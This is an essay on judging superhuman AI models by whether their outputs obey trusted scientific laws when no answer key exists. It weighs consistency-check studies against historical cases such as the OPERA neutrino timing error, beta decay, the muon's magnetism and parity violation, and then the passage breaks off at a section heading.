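# When a superhuman model would be right to break a human-stated law

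## Checking a model against stated laws instead of known answers

An AI system is superhuman on a class of questions when it answers them better than the best human experts. Chess engines passed that point long ago, and language models have passed it on some narrower tasks. Such systems are hard to supervise because people usually check a system's answers against those of someone who knows better, and here nobody does. People can still check whether the answers obey general statements that they trust. For example, a predicted chemical reaction should not create matter, and the probability that a bill passes and the probability that it fails should add up to one.

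A *domain law* is a general statement about a subject that its experts accept and expect true answers to obey. A *constraint* is such a law written so that a program can test a model's outputs against it. Rules of logic and probability can also serve as constraints. A *violation* is an output, or a set of outputs taken together, that fails the test. Constraint-based oversight means judging or training a model by its violations when there is no answer key.

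The weakness of this method is that domain laws are human theories. Some are false, and many more hold only within their *scope*, the range of conditions in which somebody has tested or proved them. A model that outperforms its supervisors will sometimes give a true answer that breaks a law they believe, so "violation" must mean only that a check failed, regardless of whether the model or the law is wrong.

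### Why nobody can mark the answers

A superhuman model is hard to evaluate when checking an answer takes the same ability as finding it. Factoring is different, because finding the prime factors of a large number can take a computer years, but anyone can check them by multiplying. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as its main example. Any spectator can see who won a game, but no human can tell whether the engine's evaluation of a position in the middle of it was correct. If a grandmaster disagreed with the engine's evaluation, the grandmaster would usually be wrong.

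*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) measured how much human labels can hurt a model's accuracy. The task was to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five human annotators got about 60% right on the test examples. A pretrained language model could reach 80%, but not when the researchers prompted it with the annotators' labels, which were perfectly consistent with one another but right only 53.8% of the time. The researchers could calculate these accuracies because the task had an answer key. Without one, the annotators' labels would have looked like an acceptable standard.

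### A proof that works without an answer key

Fluri and colleagues give the idea behind constraint checks a formal shape. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be questions and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their true answers, which exist but which nobody knows. A consistency rule pairs a relation $P$ among questions with a relation $Q$ among answers, such that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

Humans have to be able to check both relations. The tester finds questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that satisfy $P$, puts them to the model $f$, and checks whether $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ satisfy $Q$. If they don't, at least one output is wrong, because the true answers satisfy $Q$.

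The argument requires neither an expert nor knowledge of the right answer. But it doesn't identify which output is wrong, and passing the check doesn't show that any output is correct, because a model can be wrong on every question and still satisfy $Q$.

The same paper tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine of superhuman strength. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). One rule was that rotating or reflecting a position leaves its true value unchanged if it has no pawns and neither side can still castle, because the remaining rules of chess don't depend on direction. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven symmetries to each, and recorded the largest gap between evaluations. The gap exceeded 0.5 in 0.09% of the positions, or about 180 of them. When two positions have the same true value but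 their evaluations are more than 0.5 apart, at least one evaluation must be off by more than 0.25, whatever the true value is.

Three other checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. One was to mirror the position, swapping White's set-up with Black's. Another was to play a forced move, which is the only legal one and so should not change the evaluation. The third was to play the engine's own recommended move, which should not change the evaluation much.

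| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Some of the rare failures were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move that reduced Leela's own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

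On the recommended-move check, eight times as much search per position (3,200 search-tree nodes instead of 400) reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a gap counted as a failure. Looking harder for failures made more difference. At 1,600 nodes, 0.05% of randomly sampled symmetric positions produced gaps above 0.5, compared with 0.2% to 0.5% of positions that a genetic algorithm bred to maximise the gap. A low failure rate on random questions is therefore weak assurance about questions that somebody chooses deliberately.

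### The proof needs a rule without exceptions

Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules that always hold, so that every violation is a real bug. The symmetry rule meets that standard because it follows from the rules of chess, but it applies only to positions without pawns. Someone who forgot this condition and rotated ordinary endgames would find thousands of violations in correct evaluations, because rotation can move a pawn from one step short of promotion to far from it, where it is worth much less.

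The recommended-move rule is already looser. Uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on and evaluations drift towards the final result, so the authors allow a discrepancy of roughly 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left. With twenty half-moves left, that is about 0.05, the lowest threshold in the table, so a violation of that size does not prove that the model is wrong.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests language models' predictions of future sports records against the rule that the men's 100-metre world record cannot increase with time. But the official record has increased. Ben Johnson ran 9.83 seconds in 1987, and after he admitted to using steroids, the athletics federation struck out his time and the record rose to Carl Lewis's 9.92. A forecaster who predicted in early 1988 that the 1990 record would be slower than the current one would have been right but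 would have failed the check.

A domain law is usually more like the sprint rule than the symmetry rule. It summarises a great deal of experience and is nearly always true, but it has exceptions in circumstances that nobody considered when stating it. When outputs fail such a law $Q$, concluding that one of them is wrong is therefore a judgement about odds rather than a deduction, and it requires weighing the law's record against the model's.

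### Constraints as a source of training signal

Constraints can also be used in training. *Label-free training* rewards a model for agreeing with constraints, without showing it any correct answers. Stewart and Ermon (2016) gave an early demonstration in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*. They filmed 65 throws of an object and trained a small network to output the object's height in each frame. The training loss measured only how far the network's outputs for five successive frames were from the nearest parabola with the curvature set by gravity. On new images, the outputs had a 90.1% correlation with hand-marked heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on such marks.

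Their next experiment shows that a constraint alone may not be enough to train a network. The task was to locate a person walking across the picture, and the constraint was constant velocity. A network that outputs the same number for every image satisfies that constraint perfectly, and theirs always learned to do this unless the researchers prevented it. They added a reward for outputs that vary and a penalty for outputs outside a fixed range, and the correlation with the true position reached 95.4%. People do not walk at constant velocity, but the researchers had observed that the assumption roughly held in their videos, which was enough for training to work.

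The approach has since spread to engineering. *Neural Network Optimal Power Flow via Energy Gradient Flow and Unified Dynamics* (2025) describes a network that learns to find operating points for an electricity grid without solved examples. The method generates random demand patterns and trains the network to bring its outputs closer to satisfying the equations that govern power flow.

For language models, Wen and colleagues built a version that combines constraints with the model's own judgement. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high score. The score rises when the pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others, and it falls with every pair of labels that contradict each other. The constraints are simple: two different answers to a question cannot both be true, and response A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. With labels from this search,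 the model reached the 80% on the blog posts that it had not reached with human labels. The team then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. On average it matched a counterpart trained with production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

Most of the information in this method comes from the pretrained model. The constraints mainly exclude degenerate solutions, such as giving every item the same label. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the whole pipeline counts as semi-supervised, even though the procedure uses no labels, because pretraining supplied the prior. Wen and colleagues showed the limit by testing their method on a deliberately arbitrary task, in which the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, and it did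 no better than guessing.

Even the simple constraint that two different answers can't both be true is slightly overstated. It holds for a sum, which has one correct result. But the researchers also applied it to a benchmark of common misconceptions, and one of their sample questions asks for some cities that get less rain than Boston. Los Angeles and Phoenix are both true answers. The method still matched training on correct labels on that benchmark, so the overstatement seems to have done little harm there.

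### Four things that can be at fault

Suppose a model predicts the products of a reaction in a sealed vessel. The constraint requires the predicted products to weigh the same as the reactants, to within one part in ten thousand. If a prediction fails this check, any of four things may be the cause.

1. The model's answer. The predicted quantities are wrong, and rejecting them is correct.
2. The data in the check. The balance that weighed the reactants read high, so the program compared a good prediction with a bad number.
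3. The written form of the law. The program adds up the solids and liquids and leaves out the carbon dioxide. Conservation of mass is fine; the program tests something else.
4. The law itself. The vessel contains uranium undergoing fission, whose products weigh just under a tenth of a percent less than what went in. A correct prediction fails by several times the tolerance, because mass alone does not stay constant.

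If the balance, the program or the law is at fault, the model can be right. But the model can also be wrong, since a fault in one of them doesn't rule out a bad prediction.

Bad data are a serious problem in physics, where results are often checked against a simulation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) warns that a badly calibrated simulation can produce false discoveries or hide real signals. The questions put to a model can also be faulty. Fluri and colleagues generated reworded versions of forecasting questions automatically and checked them by hand, but they concede that some pairs may describe different events. The rule that both versions should get the same answer doesn't apply to those pairs, so different answers to them aren't evidence of an error.

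The printed version of Stewart and Ermon's free-fall experiment states the law of motion incorrectly. It gives the acceleration as −9.8 metres per second squared and the height as starting height, plus initial velocity times time, plus acceleration times time squared. The last term should be multiplied by one half. As printed, the constraint describes an object falling under twice the Earth's gravity, and a network that reported the true heights in metres would violate it. The published results could not have revealed the error, because the researchers scored the network by correlation, and heights that are all double the true values correlate perfectly with them.

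A fault in a law is easy to confuse with a fault in the program that encodes it. One way to tell them apart is to correct the program until it expresses exactly what the experts believe. If the violation disappears, the program was at fault. If it remains, and the data and the model's answer both hold up, the experts are wrong. A missing restriction can be either kind of fault. If the textbook limits a law to chemical reactions and the programmer left that limit out, the programmer made the mistake. If no textbook stated a limit, the law applies less widely than everyone supposed.

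### What "right to violate" means

A model is *right to violate* a constraint when the output that violates it is the true answer. If the constraint covers several outputs together, all of them must be true. Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the model reached the answer, whether it could explain itself, or whether anyone at the time could have known the answer was true.

Whether people are entitled to believe the answer or act on it is a separate question, which depends on their evidence. If a model guesses and happens to reach a true answer that contradicts a law, its supervisors have no good reason to accept it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number, in which case the model deserves no extra trust next time. Supervisors can also reasonably reject a true answer if the law had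 an excellent record and the model offered only its conclusion. Acting on an answer requires more justification than believing it, since someone may think a surprising dose of a drug is probably safe and still be wrong to prescribe it.

A person who has to use a model's output needs evidence that it is correct. For the person who sets up training, it matters whether the answers that violate the law are true, even when nobody can tell. A reward that punishes violations also pushes the model away from true answers that break the law, however reasonable it was for the supervisors to trust that law.

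### Hard and soft constraints on current models

A *hard constraint* is one that the model cannot break, because its design excludes the possibility, or one whose violation always means rejection. A *soft constraint* is one that the model may break at a stated cost, such as a penalty added to its training loss in proportion to the size of the violation. Instead of rejecting or accepting a violation automatically, a system can also pass it to human reviewers, which is called *escalation*. (Fluri and colleagues use "hard" for a rule that always holds. Here it describes how strictly people enforce a rule, and they can enforce a false one very strictly.)

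*Physics-Audited Agentic Discovery in Scientific Machine Learning* (Abueidda, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents design and train fast substitutes for engineering simulations. Fixed routines check each candidate against a list of physical requirements. Candidates that break a hard requirement cannot count as verified, while breaches of soft requirements are only recorded. In one test case, an elastic strip whose right edge moves over time, a candidate selected for low error alone had a mean error of 0.0027, almost the same as the best audited model. The researchers then gave it two histories of edge motion that were identical for the first half and different afterwards. Its predictions for the first half changed by about 63%, so it was violating causality by using later motion to predict earlier states. The system had treated causality as a soft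 requirement during the search. The researchers made it hard, with a tolerance of 5%, for the comparison afterwards, and a causality violation could keep a model from counting as verified only under that setting.

Causality is one of the safest laws in physics, and rejecting the model was surely correct. Other entries on the list hold only under certain conditions. For example, the list requires the response to two loads together to equal the sum of the responses to each, which is true of the linear materials in these tests but false of rubber under large strain. Abueidda and colleagues say that the list should include only properties valid for the regime in question. A language model drafts the list, including the tolerances and the hard or soft labels, so errors in how a law is written can now come from a model as well as a programmer. The system archives the list for people to review.

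This kind of checking after the fact is becoming normal. Grosso and colleagues write that fundamental physics is moving from algorithms whose design guarantees their statistical properties to tests on the finished model, because nobody can prove such guarantees for systems with billions of parameters. Get Physics Done, the research agent in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has a verification stage that checks results against physical dimensions, limiting cases and symmetries. *ASPIRE* (2026) gives an agent a set of physical requirements, lets it choose how to find an equation that fits the data, and checks each model it delivers against the formal requirements. Earlier equation-finding programs used such knowledge inside a fixed search procedure. The final checks matter more when the agent has more freedom to choose its method.

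There is some encouraging evidence that those checks track correctness in forecasting. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared models' violations of probability rules with their Brier scores, a standard measure of forecasting error, and found a strong correlation for certain checks. A tester could use those checks to rank forecasters before any of the events had happened. But the correlation describes forecasters on average, and an overseer usually has to decide whether to trust one particular answer.

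Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and a set of financial calculations, each altered in up to ten ways, such as new wording, shuffled options or translation. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variants, and in more than three quarters of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Comparing the two models did not reliably expose these stable errors, because the models shared 159 of them, when independent mistakes would have produced about 45.

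In the same data, about a third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with some 6% of the consistent ones. But 1,577 of the 2,378 inconsistent answers were correct, so a filter that rejected every inconsistent answer would have discarded about two right answers for each wrong one.

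## What past violations of accepted laws turned out to be

Scientists have often had to choose between a law they trusted and a result that broke it. In these historical cases, a measurement plays the role of the model's output. Sometimes the measurement was wrong. In other cases everyone had overlooked a factor or derived the wrong number from a sound law, and occasionally the law was false.

| Anomaly | Law it seemed to break | Size of the mismatch | What was at fault | Settled |
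|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Newton's law of gravity | about 2 arcminutes by 1845 | an unknown planet | 1846 |
| Orbit of Mercury | Newton's law of gravity | 43 arcseconds per century | the law | 1915 |
| Beta decay | conservation of energy | about two thirds of the maximum energy, on average | an undetected particle | 1956 |
| Tau and theta decays | parity (mirror symmetry) | opposite parities from what looked like one particle | the law | 1957 |
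| OPERA neutrinos | speed of light as a limit | 1 part in 40,000 | mainly a badly connected cable | 2012 |
| Muon magnetism | the Standard Model of particle physics | 2 parts per million | probably the predicted value | partly open |

### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011 the team running the OPERA detector, under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 km away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, but special relativity doesn't allow them to outrun light. The team put the significance at six standard deviations, which made random error alone a very unlikely explanation. They had already spent six months looking for a mistake, and they asked other physicists to find one.

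That autumn they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, so they could time each neutrino separately. Twenty neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. The repeat removed the worry about matching neutrinos to the protons that had produced them, but it used the same clocks and cables.

*Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), in its July 2012 revision, attributes the apparent faster-than-light speed of neutrinos to a poorly seated fibre-optic connector. The fibre carried a time signal 8.3 km from the surface to the underground master clock. The team had measured the signal's delay in 2006 and 2007, and in December 2011 they found it was 73 nanoseconds longer. The connector was letting too little light through, so the receiving electronics responded late, which set the detector's clock behind and made the neutrinos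 seem early. The master clock also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which shifted the recorded times the other way and hid part of the first error. After both corrections the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, so their speed was not detectably different from that of light.

The team dated the fault using cosmic-ray muons that cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 m away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, by an amount that matched the cable error. All the neutrino data came from between those dates. ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same laboratory, timed seven neutrinos from the short-pulse beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light on average (Antonello,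 Aprili and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*).

The six-standard-deviation figure accounted only for the errors the team knew about. The corrected paper puts those systematic errors at about 8 nanoseconds, and the cable error was nine times as large. The repeat run missed the cable error because whatever caused it was still there. Asking a model the same question twice often fails to catch a stable mistake for the same reason.

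Physicists also had good reason to doubt the result before anyone checked the cable. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have reached Earth about four years before the light. The supernova neutrinos had far less energy than the CERN neutrinos, so the claim could still hold if the excess speed grew with energy, but nothing else supported that assumption.

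### Energy missing from beta decay

In beta decay a nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. Both nuclei have definite energies, so if the electron carried off the whole difference, every electron from a given substance would have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons have a continuous range of energies instead.

In 1927, Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether the electrons emitted in beta decay all started with the same energy and lost some on the way out. They let a radioactive form of bismuth decay inside a calorimeter that would absorb the electrons and any energy they shed. If the electrons had all started with the same energy, the heat would have matched the maximum electron energy, about 1.05 million electronvolts per decay. They measured about 0.34 million, close to the average electron energy, which left about two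 thirds of the maximum unaccounted for.

Niels Bohr was ready to give up energy conservation in beta decay, and said in a lecture in London in May 1930 that physicists had no experimental or theoretical grounds for upholding it there. In 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater had proposed that energy is conserved only on average when light scatters off electrons, but experiments refuted this within about a year. In December 1930, in a letter to colleagues meeting in Tübingen, Wolfgang Pauli suggested a different solution, which he called a desperate remedy. He proposed that the nucleus also emits a light, electrically neutral particle, which shares the energy with the electron and escapes unnoticed.

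The two proposals differed on how much energy an electron could have. If energy balanced only on average, an occasional electron could exceed the energy difference between the nuclei, but if an unseen particle took the missing energy, none could. By 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott had argued from the data that the spectrum stops sharply at that difference. Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, which used Pauli's particle, then accounted for the spectrum's shape, and in 1936 Bohr withdrew his doubts about energy conservation.

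Nobody had detected the neutrino when Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1934 how rarely it would interact with matter. They concluded that no practical experiment could observe it. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected it in 1956 next to a nuclear reactor. Trillions of neutrinos per second passed through every square centimetre of their detector, which recorded about three events an hour.

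The law and the measurements were both correct. The law seemed to be violated only because the calculation left out one term, just as the mass check left out the carbon dioxide.

### The muon's magnetism and a prediction that moved

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The simplest quantum theory gives its magnetic strength, $g$, as exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise it slightly, and physicists measure the excess as

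$$a_\mu = \frac{g-2}{2}.$$

Every kind of particle, including undiscovered ones, contributes to $a_\mu$, the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. If the measured value differed from the value calculated from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, that would therefore be evidence of something new.

For about twenty years, the measured magnetic moment of the muon differed from the Standard Model's prediction. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a value above the prediction, and the gap grew to around 3.5 standard deviations as the calculations improved. Fermilab repeated the experiment with better equipment. Its first result, reported in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. The two results combined were 4.2 standard deviations above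 it.

The measured value has held up. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives Fermilab's final figure, accurate to 127 parts per billion. It also corrects the earlier Fermilab results, partly because of a sign error in one small term. The largest correction was 98 parts per billion, far smaller than the gap to be explained, which was about 2,000 parts per billion.

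The prediction changed instead. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the hadronic vacuum polarisation, the contribution in which the short-lived particles are made of quarks. It makes up only 0.006% of $a_\mu$, but it is very hard to calculate. Until recently physicists inferred it from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. The other method, lattice QCD, calculates it directly from the theory of the strong force by simulating a small grid of space and time on a supercomputer.

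The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group that maintains the reference prediction, used collider data in 2020 and switched to lattice results in 2025. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) compares the two estimates of the leading part of the contribution, which are 6,931 ± 40 and 7,132 ± 61 in units of $10^{-11}$. The estimate rose by five times the uncertainty stated in 2020. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the new value, experiment exceeds theory by 38 ± 63, a difference smaller than its uncertainty. If the 2020 prediction had been kept, the final measurement would differ from it by almost six standard deviations, more than the five that particle physicists normally require to claim a discovery.

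There were good reasons for the switch. A lattice group called BMW first reached a useful precision in 2020, and its members were surprised to get a result that was close to the measured magnetism and conflicted with the collider data. In 2024 the group redid the calculation with the data multiplied by unknown random numbers until the analysis was final, so that nobody could steer it towards a preferred answer (Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues, 2026, *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*). Two other groups have obtained compatible results. Meanwhile, the collider data sets had begun to disagree. A new measurement by the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk came out well above the earlier ones, and a panel of experts who questioned its team found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues say they know of no scientific grounds for discarding any of the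 data sets, and that no meaningful average of them is possible.

The disagreement was between theory and experiment, but it is now between two ways of calculating what the theory predicts, and it is still large. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, calculated a smaller, related term and found it 4.6 standard deviations from estimates that use the older collider data without CMD-3. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) argues that the collider data need a correction for a quantum mixing effect, which would close most of the gap. Aguillard and colleagues write that experiment can't be firmly compared with theory until someone explains the difference.

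In 2021, people who said the muon was breaking the Standard Model were comparing a measurement with a prediction based on both the model and a set of collider measurements. The prediction could therefore be wrong even if the model was right. A constraint that contains a number derived from a law has the same weakness, and the number's error bar can be much too small.

### Parity

Under parity conservation, the mirror image of any physical process is also possible and equally likely. By the mid-1950s physicists had two particles, which they called tau and theta, with the same mass and lifetime as far as anyone could measure. Tau decayed into three pions and theta into two. The two sets of pions had opposite parity, so if the law held, tau and theta had to be different particles that happened to have the same mass and lifetime.

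In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang reviewed the evidence for parity conservation and found it strong for electromagnetism and for the force that holds nuclei together. Physicists had assumed that the law also held for the weak force, which causes beta decay and the decays of the tau and theta particles, but no experiment had tested it there.

Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington then tested parity conservation in the decay of radioactive cobalt. They cooled the cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. A mirror can reverse the spin while leaving an emitted electron's direction unchanged, so parity conservation requires equal numbers of electrons along the spin and against it, but many more came out against it. When the researchers reversed the field, the imbalance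 reversed too, and it disappeared within minutes as the cobalt warmed up and the nuclei lost their alignment. In January 1957 a group at Columbia University confirmed the violation in the decay of muons and also made an early measurement of the muon's $g$. Tau and theta turned out to be one particle, now called the kaon.

Just before he heard that parity was violated, Pauli wrote to a friend that he would bet a large sum on a symmetric result. He was wrong, though he had been right to defend energy conservation earlier. Both times he was defending a law with an excellent record against a puzzling decay. Energy conservation had no untested area as conspicuous as parity's, but nobody pointed out parity's until 1956.

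### The same rescue, tried twice

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades the planet was drifting from its calculated path. By 1845 it was off by about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that Newton's inverse-square law might not hold exactly so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed the law held and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. On the night of 23 September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

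In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun advances slowly, and after he allowed for the pull of every known planet, 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. Later work revised the figure to 43. He proposed an unseen planet, or several small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor soon reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, and Le Verrier calculated an orbit for the new planet, which was named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for almost fifty years, mostly during eclipses. In 1878 two observers thought they saw it, but nobody could confirm their sightings.

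The discrepancy in Mercury's motion came from an error in Newton's law of gravity, though the first attempt to replace the law also failed. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury's motion could be explained if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Within a decade, improved calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity, without adjusting any number to fit. General relativity reduces to Newton's law where gravity is weak and motion is slow.

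Uranus and Mercury both strayed slightly from the orbits that Newton's law and the known bodies implied, and Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain each case. Nothing in the tables of positions showed that he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. Astronomers had to search for the planets, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. How much a failed search counts against a proposed object depends on whether the search should have found it. A Vulcan heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during an eclipse, so the failure to see it was evidence against it. Pauli's neutrino also went undetected for twenty-six years, but Fermi's theory implied that the detectors of the time would miss it, so the failure to detect it was almost no evidence against it.

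### Duhem on what a failed test refutes

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) why anomalies are ambiguous in this way. A law alone doesn't predict a reading on an instrument. The physicist also needs assumptions about the instrument, the conditions, the other objects present and the mathematics. If $L$ is the law, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the other assumptions and $O$ is the expected observation, then

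$$(L \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \implies O.$$

When $O$ fails to appear, logic allows only the conclusion that at least one member of the bundle is false:

$$\neg L \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_n.$$

To compare the speed of the neutrinos with that of light, the OPERA team had to correct for many delays, including 10,085 nanoseconds in the timing signals at CERN, about 41,000 in the fibre at Gran Sasso and 4,263 between the master clock and the detector. The effect they reported was about 0.15% of the fibre delay alone.

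Duhem thought that what he called good sense would guide a physicist in choosing which assumption to give up. He accepted that good sense has no exact rules and that two reasonable people can disagree for a time, as Bohr and Pauli later did. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of the others.

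In practice, the assumptions behind a failed test are rarely equally safe, because researchers can test many of them separately. The OPERA team didn't need to debate relativity once they had measured the fibre again and compared their clock with LVD's. Colleagues of the CMD-3 team tried to check its measurement in the same way and so far haven't found anything wrong. Duhem's argument holds for a single failed test, but it has much less bearing on what people can learn from ten tests that share only some of their assumptions.

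### Kuhn on the value of resistance

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists are usually right to resist anomalies. Every theory always fails to fit some observations, so if any one failure were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject them all.

One of his examples is the Moon. For about sixty years, calculations from Newton's law gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. In 1747 Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, while most astronomers waited. Two years later he carried the calculation further than he and earlier mathematicians had before, and found that the original law gave the right answer. As with the muon, a poor derivation had made the law look false.

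Kuhn also argues that commitment to a law makes anomalies visible. Nobody would have noticed the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit without decades of effort to make Newton's theory fit the planets exactly. And because scientists don't give up a theory easily, the anomalies that overturn one have usually resisted skilled attempts to explain them away.

Karl Popper objected that a scientist who takes the ruling theory for granted has been badly taught, and that such habits endanger science. Some cases support him. In 1928, for example, Richard Cox and two colleagues scattered electrons from beta decay twice and saw an asymmetry. No one at the time saw it as a threat to the law of parity conservation, and physicists recognised it as a probable sign of parity violation only after 1957.

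The usefulness of resistance therefore depends on whether the anomaly stays on record. Astronomers kept a record of Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds for half a century, so Einstein could use them to test general relativity. Physicists who attributed Cox's result to some defect in the apparatus had no unexplained result to revisit. A rule that rejects a model's violations and deletes them has the drawbacks of Kuhn's policy without its main benefit.

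### Laudan's list of discarded theories

Mercury and parity raise the question of how many of today's accepted laws will also turn out to be false. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that a theory's success is not good evidence that it is true. He listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric (heat as a fluid) and the ether thought to carry light. He claimed that the list could be extended almost indefinitely, and guessed that for every successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, a historian could find half a dozen whose objects don't exist. If most successful past theories were false, today's probably are too.

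Some critics, including Stathis Psillos, shorten the list by counting a theory as successful only if it correctly predicted something it wasn't designed to fit. This removes the humours and the spheres but leaves the ether, since Augustin Fresnel's wave theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the centre of a round shadow.

John Worrall argued in 1989 that scientists discarded Fresnel's picture of the ether but kept his equations, which follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Similarly, Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a correct formula for the speed of sound using caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, and scientists kept the formula after they abandoned caloric. This argument matters most for constraints, because a program usually checks a formula and not the physical picture behind it. But a formula that survives can turn out to have a narrower scope. Newton's formula for gravity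 is still used, but it does not match Mercury's orbit to the precision of nineteenth-century astronomy.

Other replies concern the statistics. Marc Lange noted in 2002 that a few unstable questions can supply most of the discarded theories. Suppose nine of a field's ten questions have kept their first answer and the tenth has had nine. A historian would count eighteen theories, eight of them abandoned, although the answer to only one question has changed. Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples are old, that about four fifths of scientific work dates from after 1950, and that the best-supported theories have hardly changed in that time. P. Kyle Stanford replies to such arguments by saying that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the alternative that later replaced their theory, and would not notice if they were failing now.

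Stanford's point seems especially relevant to a superhuman model, which might propose an alternative that no human had conceived. But Laudan's induction, even if sound, supports only the claim that some accepted laws are false somewhere. It gives no reason to think that a particular violation is a case where the law is false.

### Why these cases give no rate

The law was false in two of the table's six cases, but this fraction can't be used to estimate how many serious violations are real discoveries, because of how cases get into such tables.

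Histories of physics can badly mislead readers about how often results that contradict accepted laws turn out to be right. Suppose physicists report 1,000 such results over a century, and five are right. Historians write about four of the five, because those changed physics, and about three of the 995 failures, because those were spectacular. A reader of the histories would conclude that 57% of such results are right (four in seven), when the true rate is 0.5%. OPERA's faster-than-light neutrino result is famous because it reached newspapers around the world before anyone found the loose cable behind it. Similar errors that are found and fixed the same afternoon leave no record.

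True violations that were mistaken for errors can also go missing from the record. Cox's asymmetry is known only because physicists went back and looked for it after experiments had shown that parity is not always conserved. The chemist Dan Shechtman nearly lost the argument over quasicrystals, and the software that processed satellite readings flagged low ozone values over Antarctica as suspect before anyone announced an ozone hole. Nobody knows how many true violations researchers have removed as outliers. Labels also change over time. A table compiled in 2021 might well have listed the muon's magnetic moment as a likely failure of the Standard Model.

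Even an accurate count of human claims of violations would be hard to apply to a model. A physicist who finds an apparent violation usually spends months trying to explain it away before publishing, as the OPERA team did, so published claims have already been screened. A model can produce thousands of apparent violations in an afternoon without any such screening.

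## Writing a law down so that a violation can be interpreted

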